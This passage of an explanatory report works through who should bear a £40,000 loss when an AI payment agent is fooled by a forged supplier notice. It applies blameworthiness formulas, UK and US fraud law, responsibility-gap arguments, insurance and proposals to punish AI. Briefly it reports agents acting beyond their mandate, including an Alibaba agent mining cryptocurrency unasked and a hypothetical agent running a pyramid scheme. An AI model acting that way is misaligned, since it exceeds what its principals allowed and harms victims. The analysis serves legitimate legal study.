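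The measure is less useful when harm requires several acts in a row, as in most payment frauds. In variant A, the thief and the employee who approved the payment both score 1, because the payment depended on both the forgery and the approval.

The score can also differ from a court's answer. If the forgery in variant C would have fooled any employee, a civil court would say that switching off the approval step made no difference. In the simplest model of the case, the manager who switched it off still scores 1/2, because his decision would have mattered if one other thing had changed, namely if the employee had been more sceptical.

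The score also depends on the model. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her score is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, and 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit. If the modeller then excludes the possibility that Billy misses, because he never does, her score returns to 1/2.

None of this accounts for what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. It is the average of a person's responsibility across the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought the ten rifles equally likely to have the live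 bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The manager in variant C might have thought there was a 94 per cent chance that no forgery would arrive, a 4 per cent chance of a crude one that an employee would catch, and a 2 per cent chance of one that would fool everybody. His responsibility in those situations is 0, 1 and 1/2, so his degree of blame is 0.05.

Whoever applies the formula still has to decide whether to use what the agent thought or what the agent should have thought. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given what he knew, but high given what he would have known if he had read the literature and checked the patient. Zimmerman and Hart disagreed about much the same question.

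### How much safer could each party have made it?

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out what else a person could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put this at the centre of a different measure. They compare what a person did with each alternative and calculate:

*d* × (*N* − *c*)/*N*

Here *d* is how much the alternative would have reduced the chance of harm, and *c* is its extra cost to the person, or zero if it cost no more. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any alternative. The person's blameworthiness is the highest score among the alternatives.

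The cost matters because people don't usually blame Bob for failing to save Tom if he could only have done so by dying in Tom's place. *N* determines how much the cost reduces the blame. When *N* is large, the cost has almost no effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is partly subjective.

The table applies the formula to variant C with invented figures. The agent pays the thief in 40 per cent of such attempts, *N* is £10,000, and each cost covers the manufacturer's whole contract.

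| Party | Alternative | Chance of payment | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model better | 30 per cent | £2,000 | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 |
| Deployer | Have the service call the supplier | 2 per cent | £500 | 0.38 × 0.95 = 0.361 |
| User | Leave the approval setting on | 10 per cent | £200 | 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294 |
| Attacker | Send no forgery | 0 per cent | £0 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 |

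The user scores 0.294 even though an employee might have missed this particular forgery, because the formula uses the chances as they were beforehand.

The scores add up to 1.135, so they are not shares of a whole. Each score compares one party's conduct with what that party could have done, assuming everyone else's conduct stays the same. The total exceeds one because several parties could each have prevented most of the harm alone.

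The total can also be far too low. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each gets little blame because one boat's restraint wouldn't save the stock, although together they could easily have saved it. Something similar could happen with the invoice service. The software firm might not build a warning screen because the manufacturer's staff never read warnings, and the manufacturer might not train its staff to read them because the service never shows any. Each firm would then score zero for that failure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide a group's blame among its members.

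It is also strange that the thief scores only slightly more than the software firm. The gap is small partly because the table assumes an attack. The thief knew there would be one, but the other parties knew only that there might be. If they reasonably put the chance at one in fifty, their scores fall to 0.0016, 0.0072 and 0.0059, while his stays at 0.40.

The other reason is that the formula leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her act been unable to affect it. The thief would not have forged the notice if it couldn't have brought him money. The software firm would have left out the call to save £500 whether or not that made fraud easier. So the thief intended the loss and the firm didn't, but a judge could not learn this from the blameworthiness scores alone.

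Entering zero as the thief's cost also involves a moral judgement. By staying honest he would have given up an expected £16,000, which is 40 per cent of £40,000. If that counted as a cost, *N* would have to be more than £16,000. With *N* at £20,000, the thief would score 0.08 and the developer 0.09. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller decide which costs count, and a sensible modeller will not count the money a thief gives up by not stealing.

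### Splitting the £40,000

The thief owes the manufacturer the full £40,000. He can't reduce this by arguing that his victim was careless, because the House of Lords ruled out that defence to deceit in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002). If nobody can find him, one option is to divide the loss in proportion to the other three parties' scores, which add up to 0.735. The developer would bear £4,354, the deployer £19,646 and the user £16,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't propose this step, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

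| Change to the assumptions | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4,354 | £19,646 | £16,000 |
| Cost counts for more (*N* = £2,500) | £1,333 | £20,267 | £18,400 |
| Cost doesn't count | £5,128 | £19,487 | £15,385 |
| Approval would have cut the chance only to 30 per cent | £5,937 | £26,790 | £7,273 |
| Deployer could not have known of the risk | £8,556 | £0 | £31,444 |
| Deployer could not have known because the developer hid it | £22,552 | £0 | £17,448 |

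The disputed facts, especially how often an employee would have caught the forgery, affect the division of blame more than the choice of *N* does. Engineers can estimate how better training would change the agent's behaviour by replaying the attack many times, as Anthropic did after its agents' break-ins. It is harder to estimate how carefully an employee would have read a notice he never saw.

The fifth row applies if the software firm could not have known that forged notices could fool its agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a judge to use the probabilities that a party should have had, so a firm that never looked for the danger gets no benefit from its ignorance. Their example is a drunk driver who sincerely thinks he is safe. But if even a careful firm would have seen no risk, the software firm's *d* is zero and so is its score. The manufacturer's bill then almost doubles, although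 its conduct has not changed. That seems unfair, and it happens because the method makes the blameworthy parties cover the whole loss between them.

In the last row, the developer knew about the weakness from its own tests and kept quiet. Telling the software firm would have been a better alternative than more training. If the firm would have responded by calling suppliers, disclosure would have cut the chance of payment to 2 per cent at almost no cost. The developer's score then rises from 0.08 to 0.38, and it bears more than half of the loss. It is right that silence raises the developer's score, but this happens only if someone thinks to include disclosure among the alternatives.

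Dividing the loss in proportion to the scores also ignores how the precautions overlap. Once the service calls every supplier, an employee's approval adds little. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a method for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. In one of its examples, an outcome requires one particular player and at least one of two others. Chockler and Halpern's method would give all three players 1/2 each, although only the first is indispensable. The standard Shapley calculation gives that player 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

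In the invoice case, the same idea means adding the three firms' precautions one at a time and crediting each firm with the resulting fall in risk, averaged over the six possible orders. If each precaution always removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and the cost of precautions is ignored, the developer bears £3,912, the deployer £21,577 and the user £14,511. These shares always add up to the whole loss, but someone has to estimate how well every combination of precautions would have worked.

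### Percentages in court

Since 1945, English courts have been able to reduce a careless claimant's damages by a percentage. Before then, a claimant whose own carelessness contributed to an accident often got nothing. The court now makes whatever reduction it thinks "just and equitable". Judges don't calculate this figure, but decide it by considering how much each party's conduct contributed to the harm and how blameworthy it was.

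Courts sometimes use standard figures. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), Lord Denning suggested how much to reduce damages for people who had not worn a seat belt in a car crash. The reduction would be 25 per cent if a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, 15 per cent if it would have made them a good deal less severe, and nothing if it would have made no difference.

Denning asked a similar question to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, but about the crash that happened rather than crashes that might have happened. In variant C, the manufacturer could receive £16,000 more under his approach. If an employee would certainly have approved this forgery, leaving the approval setting off made no difference, so the manufacturer's damages would not be reduced.

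Suppose instead that a court sets the manufacturer's share at 40 per cent and finds both the AI company and the software firm liable for the rest. In England, the manufacturer could recover the remaining £24,000 from either of them, and whichever paid could claim a contribution from the other. If the software firm were bankrupt, the AI company would have to pay the full £24,000. Many American states have limited or abolished this kind of joint liability. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the AI company would owe £4,354.

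Many American states also award nothing to a claimant whose share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent, and a few still award nothing to a claimant with any fault. States disagree about whether a jury should assign a percentage to someone who did the harm deliberately. If a jury used all four scores, the missing thief's share would be about 35 per cent, or £14,097. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of the law on apportionment, a defendant who failed to guard against that particular kind of deliberate harm would have to pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

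The manufacturer's claim against the software firm would probably be for breach of contract. If the firm broke a promise to take reasonable care, and would have owed the same duty without a contract, English courts can reduce the manufacturer's damages because of its own carelessness. If the firm had instead promised that its service would never pay an unverified account, the manufacturer's carelessness would not normally reduce the damages.

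### Half from each bank

British rules on payment fraud split losses almost without measuring fault. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund many customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers within the UK. The customer's bank pays the refund and recovers half of it from the bank that received the money. In *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) reasoned that both banks can detect possible fraud and then refuse a payment or block an account.

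The customer's bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000. The cap was going to be £415,000, according to the PSR's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023), but the regulator proposed the lower figure a month before the scheme began. The scheme doesn't cover international payments, so it would not have helped Fiona Philipp.

A customer can lose the refund through gross negligence, which the bank has to prove. This exception doesn't apply if vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. Under the PSR's *Specific Requirement 1* (2023), a bank may expect customers to consider warnings from the bank or the police, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. Only the first of these concerns care before paying. According to the PSR (2026), in the first 18 months banks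 rejected only 3 per cent of claims for insufficient care by the customer.

The scheme covers the manufacturer only if it is a microenterprise, which broadly means that it has fewer than ten staff and a small turnover. In that case, the manufacturer could recover almost all of its £40,000. Each bank would bear about £20,000, and the software firm and AI company would pay nothing under the scheme.

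The banks had wanted something closer to comparative fault. UK Finance (2022), their trade association, proposed reducing each refund in proportion to the customer's negligence and splitting the remaining refund equally between the two banks. If the manufacturer were 40 per cent at fault, it would get £24,000 back and each bank would pay £12,000. The regulator kept the gross negligence test. That test makes claims quicker to settle, but a slightly careless customer gets the same refund as a careful one.

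AI agents make the scheme harder to apply. It covers a payment if the customer "has been deceived into granting that authorisation". In variant A, the forgery deceived an employee into approving the new account. In variant C, the manufacturer gave its permission before the thief appeared, and the thief deceived only the agent. A bank could argue that nobody had deceived its customer. The manufacturer's best answer is that the agent gave the payment order on its behalf, so deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the customer. Variant B raises a similar problem if the name mismatch came from a bank's warning that only the agent read. It would be hard to call the manufacturer grossly negligent for ignoring a warning that none of its staff saw, unless letting the agent receive such warnings alone was itself grossly negligent.

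The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, plans a framework for AI agents in finance that will cover delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the equal split has reduced fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023. That is equivalent to £73 million a year, while the extra work cost payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year. Receiving banks had a new reason to look for fraudsters among their own customers, because they now had to pay half of each refund.

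Frontier Economics could not isolate the scheme's effect because the scheme applied to every firm at once. Frontier's main evidence that the scheme mattered is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. But firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, which weakens this evidence.

More recently, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from payments customers were tricked into making rose 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. Those figures come from UK Finance, which counts claims when banks close them, whereas Frontier Economics counted scams when they happened. Both sets of figures could be right, but the rise is a reason to doubt that the improvement lasted.

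UK Finance now wants stronger obligations on technology and telecommunications companies, whose services fraudsters use to reach their victims. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the PSR promises data on which platforms fraudsters use most. It has scheduled a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The listed topics include guidance on how much care customers must take, but not the equal split or the cap.

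### Making the best-placed party pay

American courts sometimes put an entire payment loss on whoever could best have prevented it. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), fraudsters used hacked email accounts to send a buyer new bank details for a $570,000 truck purchase, and the buyer sent the money to the fraudsters. A federal judge in Florida left the loss with the buyer because it had received conflicting payment instructions and could have phoned the seller to check.

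In a similar dispute between two car dealers, *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), the Sixth Circuit told the trial court to divide the loss if both had been careless. Under this approach, a supplier whose hacked email account helped the fraudster might not be able to make the buyer pay the full amount again.

The rules for banks are stricter about what counts as knowledge. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted, a receiving bank can usually rely on the account number in a payment order even if the name doesn't match, unless it knows about the mismatch. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a company sent more than $550,000 to a fraudster who had posed as its supplier. The credit union's software had flagged the mismatched name, but no employee had read the warning. The Fourth Circuit held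 that the credit union was not liable because it did not actually know about the mismatch. This rule gives a bank little reason to have anyone read its software's warnings. The agent's log in Variant B contains the same kind of unread warning.

With these invented figures, the software firm is best placed to prevent the loss. If an attack is certain, calling suppliers costs the firm £500 and leaves an expected loss of £800, for a total of £1,300. The total is £4,200 for the user's approval and £14,000 for better training. Making the firm bear the whole £40,000 loss would give it a strong reason to call suppliers.

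It would also give the manufacturer no reason to keep the approval setting on. Approval costs £200 and would save another £600 if it still removed three-quarters of the remaining risk, so having both would be cheapest. The software firm could give the manufacturer a reason by making approval a condition of its contract. But approval may not save anything more if the employee who approves the change sees only the forgery.

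### Mapping who influenced whom

Mukherjee and Chang call their graph of who influenced whom the Operational Agency Graph. They apply their framework to five kinds of case, including a self-driving car crash, a biased hiring system and price-fixing by algorithms. In the invoice case, lines would run from the AI company to the model, from the software firm to the payment rules, from the manufacturer to the approval setting, and from the thief to the forged notice. All four lines would meet at the agent's decision to pay.

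Such a graph would include companies like Railway in the PocketOS case, and it helps show where a precaution could have stopped the chain of events.

Dividing culpability is harder. A line from the software firm to the payment shows that the firm influenced it, but not whether its share should be 20 per cent or 50. To set that share, a court needs estimates of how much each party could have reduced the risk, and at what cost, which are the inputs to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Mukherjee and Chang's evidence about a system's goals, predictions and safety design can help a court judge whether those estimates are plausible, but there is no obvious way to convert it into percentages. A court would also have to avoid counting one fault against two companies, since a weak safety design may show up both in the model and in the service built on it.

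The graph also encourages hindsight bias, because someone draws it after the harm. It shows only the route the money took, which makes that route look more obvious than it was. Before the attack, the software firm might have been worrying about dishonest employees, duplicate invoices and stolen passwords as well as forged notices. A fair graph would include those risks and what the firm spent to prevent them.

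## What if everyone was careful and the attacker is never found?

Suppose everyone in variant A of the invoice case had taken more care. The AI company had tested its model against fraud and published the results. The software firm's service refused new bank details until an employee had rung the supplier, and the employee rang the number already on file. But the thief had hijacked the supplier's phone line, and an accomplice confirmed the change. The thief had also opened the new account in the supplier's name, so a name check found nothing wrong. The police never identified him.

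The manufacturer still owes its supplier £40,000, and it has no one to sue for negligence because everyone it can find was careful. Suppose it also has 60 employees, which makes it too big for the banks' refund scheme.

### Is there a gap in responsibility?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that some machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that keeps learning may do things its maker could not predict. Matthias wrote that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). As Krook summarizes the choice in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), society must then either ban such machines or accept the gap.

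Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) restates its first step for AI agents in general. Applied to a weapon that kills soldiers who are trying to surrender, the argument runs as follows:

1. Responsibility must lie with the developers, the user or the machine.
2. The developers are not responsible if they warned that the weapon might choose its own targets.
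3. The commander who used it is not responsible, because he could not control its choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

This argument fails at the first step in Variant A, because the list leaves out the attacker. The attacker committed fraud and deserves the blame, whether or not the police find him. The argument fits better if nobody lied. For example, an agent that had passed every sensible test might confuse two suppliers with similar names and pay the wrong one.

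Even then, the responsibility gap may not be unusual. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, with "deflationists", who doubt that it is a real problem. If a tree falls on a parked car even though the tree's owner had it inspected every year, nobody is to blame, and nobody thinks morality has failed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenged those who worry about such gaps to explain why the gaps are bad.

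Firms could turn wrongs into accidents by replacing staff with software, but a firm may be to blame for doing so if the software makes more mistakes than the staff did. If it makes no more mistakes, there is little to object to, because the change reduces wrongdoing.

Another reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that blameless people can still owe something. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on. In the debate about machines, Daniel Tigard emphasizes responsibility for putting things right in future. Trystan Goetze argues that people can be responsible for a machine's actions because they are closely connected with it. The software firm could therefore owe the manufacturer an explanation and a better check, even though its old check was reasonable.

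People can also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could do this for an autonomous weapon. The software firm could similarly promise to refund any payment its agent sends to the wrong account. Such a promise can settle who pays and who explains, but it can't put a careful person at fault. Someone who guarantees a friend's rent must pay if the friend doesn't, but nobody thinks she has done anything wrong.

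Variant A therefore leaves a gap in compensation but not in blame, because the thief is culpable and the manufacturer can't recover its money. Confusing the two gaps can lead to injustice. John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no suitable person exists. The manufacturer's employee who rang the supplier is an obvious scapegoat, but dismissing him would not recover the £40,000.

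Sometimes no one seems to be at fault only because the evidence is missing. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes agents that pass work to other companies' agents without recording what they passed on. If the third agent in such a chain pays a thief, one of the companies may have been careless, but a court can't tell which. Srinivasan proposes requiring logs at every handover. She also suggests that lawmakers could have courts presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer shows otherwise.

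### Crimes that the user never asked for

Krook argues that AI agents are opening a gap in criminal law. In his first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hires people online to register the company and run its meetings, and invents a fringe religion to inspire its followers. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent can't be a defendant.

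The people it hired, whom Krook calls taskers, may be innocent agents. In another scenario, a user plans to rob a bank and his agent hires separate people to rent a van, drive it and teach him to pick locks. The user is guilty, but the person who rented the van may not know what it is for. Agents can already hire people through a website called RentAHuman, where one agent offered to pay somebody to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

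Krook's scenario of an unknown user is closest to variant A. The user hides his identity, so a tasker may be the only person the police can find. Krook notes that the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible.

Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, depending on what it knew or how careless it was, and is not liable in nine. The AI agent accounts for five of those nine, since it can't be guilty in any scenario, so we can infer little from the count about how often a crime would leave nobody to prosecute.

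The user in the pyramid scheme may also be in more trouble than Krook's table suggests. He gave an agent an open-ended order, the means to pay people and no supervision. If he had done the same with a human assistant, he could expect the scheme's victims to sue him, and a court could find him negligent for setting no limits. If somebody had died, a prosecutor could consider gross negligence manslaughter. Once he discovers the scheme, he can't let it continue and still claim that he didn't know. A tasker who suspects a crime and avoids asking about it would also struggle to claim ignorance.

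Krook accepts that negligence covers some of these cases, but thinks users often can't foresee what an agent will do. That excuse weakens as reports of unexpected behavior accumulate, such as the one Krook cites of an Alibaba agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. So the gap he describes is mainly in crimes that require intention or knowledge, and is much smaller in civil law. This doesn't help the manufacturer in variant A, because everyone it could sue was careful.

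### Who should bear a blameless loss?

Lawmakers could deal with the missing £40,000 in at least four ways.

| Approach | Who pays | Effect on incentives | Does it confuse paying with being at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The software firm or the AI company | Rewards them for finding new precautions; users may take less care | It can, because a court orders a named firm to pay |
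| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, from the premiums of every firm that must insure | Good if safer firms pay lower premiums | Less, because everyone pays before anything goes wrong |
| Common fund | Every firm that pays a levy | Weak if careful and careless firms pay the same | Hardly at all |
| Leave the loss where it falls | The manufacturer | Users choose services carefully; suppliers have less reason to improve them | No, though the victim may feel blamed |

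Strict liability makes someone pay without proof of carelessness. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. He had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. Krook suggests borrowing from Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does however careful he was, while the keeper of a dog generally pays only if he knew it was dangerous in the relevant way. The comparison fits deception poorly. It is already well known that attackers can fool AI agents, so every agent would count as a known danger, including one that makes fewer mistakes than a human clerk.

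Between a business and its customers, strict liability works much like insurance. Suppose the software firm has 10,000 customers, and each year one in 2,000 loses £40,000 although everyone was careful. If the firm has to refund those five losses, which total £200,000, it can cover them by adding £20 a year to each subscription. Most customers would probably prefer that to a small chance of losing £40,000, but they could also buy insurance themselves.

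The case for strict liability is stronger when the victim is an outsider, like the clinic whose vaccines spoiled when the warehouse's agent cut the power. The European Union's product liability directive would not help the clinic, because only natural persons can claim.

Compulsory liability insurance wouldn't be enough on its own, because it pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, and in variant A nobody the manufacturer can find is liable. Lawmakers would have to combine it with strict liability or require insurance that pays the victim directly.

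A common fund is the best way to compensate victims when the attacker is never found. British motor insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau in 1946 to compensate people injured by untraced drivers, and they finance it through a levy. A similar fund could pay when nobody can identify the thief or find a solvent owner for the agent. It would have to guard against invented claims, since a dishonest company could pay an accomplice and blame an unknown hacker.

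By default, the common law leaves the loss with the victim. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". This rule is tolerable for the manufacturer, which chose the service and could have insured itself, but harsh on the clinic.

As long as liability is civil, none of the four approaches requires calling a careful firm blameworthy. Krook also proposes strict criminal liability for users and taskers who take commonly known risks, and for developers whose agents endanger society as a whole. This would seriously confuse having to pay with being at fault, because a conviction is a public judgment that the defendant did wrong.

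### What insurers covered in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers absorbed AI losses under policies that neither promised nor excluded cover, which *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for claims about products, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A companion form does the same for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third form excludes all these harms from general liability policies, according to the Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

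These forms make little difference to variant A, because a misdirected payment is neither an injury nor damage to property. They matter more in the warehouse case. If the warehouse company's insurer had added the third exclusion, it could refuse to cover the clinic's claim for the vaccines.

*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), presented to a forum of the Lloyd's insurance market in April 2026, includes a much broader "absolute exclusion". It excludes claims that arise from the use of AI "by any person or entity", including a policyholder's failure to detect AI-generated messages from a third party. If the thief had used a chatbot to write the forged notice, an insurer could try to rely on this clause even if the policyholder used no AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has already introduced an exclusion with the same opening words, according to the Big "I".

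Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policies rather than excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorized access, so they may not cover a loss that an agent causes with access its user deliberately gave it.

For variant A, the most useful policy is crime insurance. The National Law Review explains that ordinary crime policies are narrow, and that insurers often dispute whether a company tricked into paying has suffered a "direct" loss. Companies can buy additional coverage for losses to fraudsters who impersonate a supplier, such as Chubb's *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage for Crime Insurance*. This would suit the manufacturer in variant A, where the thief deceived an employee. In variant C he deceived only the software, so a policy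 that refers to a deceived employee might not pay.

Armilla AI advertises specialist insurance of up to $25 million that explicitly covers claims over an agent's incorrect decisions and improper use of tools. But this is liability insurance, so it would protect the software firm if the manufacturer had a good claim against it, and in variant A the manufacturer has no such claim.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the public positions insurers had taken, 52.7 per cent offered cover, 27.5 per cent were silent or unclear, and 19.7 per cent excluded the threat. The 52.7 per cent figure probably overstates what insurers would pay for, because a threat counted as covered if the insurer's marketing named it.

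Insurers have little experience to base their prices on. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI barely appear. The actuary James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, adds that agents behave unpredictably and leave sparse records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that exclusions don't solve this problem, because they remove insurers from the market with no clear way to return.

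The greatest worry is that many customers could suffer the same loss at once. The £20 premium works only if few customers lose money each year. If one new trick fooled the agent for all 10,000 customers in the same week, they would lose £400 million. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across many policyholders. For the most extreme risks, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass large losses to investors) or government support.

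### Punishing the agent itself

If no human deserves punishment, some legal scholars would consider punishing the machine. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. The program learns from the students' online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die, even though its programmers and the university took reasonable care. They call such a case a "Hard AI Crime" because no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability.

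They think punishing AI systems could express society's condemnation and encourage those who build and use AI to prevent such crimes. They also point out that courts already convict companies. But they conclude that the drawbacks are too great. Legislators would have to make AI systems legal persons, people might come to expect human judgement from them, and the systems might gradually acquire rights, as companies have.

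Even if the law allowed the agent in variant A to be tried, the agent could raise the same defense of honest mistake as the employee, because it treated the thief's account as the supplier's. A court that convicted the agent would be holding it to a stricter standard than a person.

It is also unclear whom the court would be punishing. Krook observes that if the court banned the copy of the agent that made the payment, the user could start another. If it banned the whole model, it would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether the law should count AIs by model, by running copy or by shared goals, and find no easy answer.

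A developer can retrain a model and replace every copy the developer controls. This is a good way to prevent further harm, but it is closer to recalling a car with faulty brakes than to punishing a criminal, because nobody has to decide that the model was guilty. It also doesn't reach copies that other people have saved.

According to Krook, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein propose grouping a person's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that can own money, make contracts and pay fines. Copying an agent would not avoid a fine, because the corporation would pay it. But an owner could leave the corporation with almost no money, so legislators would need to require it to hold enough funds or insurance.

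Abbott and Sarch would rather hold a human or a company responsible. Their "Responsible Person" would normally be the manufacturer or supplier of a commercial AI system, and would commit an offence by unreasonably failing to supervise it. The offence depends on the person's own conduct, so it would not apply to a software firm that had supervised its agent properly.

They also consider holding the Responsible Person strictly liable, perhaps only to a fine. That is hard to reconcile with their objection, elsewhere in the article, that strict criminal liability for developers punishes the innocent. They suggest that someone who accepts the role may owe society a special duty to control the risk. But accepting the role does not make a careful person guilty of what later goes wrong. If the aim is to return £40,000 to the manufacturer, a civil duty to pay would do that without a conviction.
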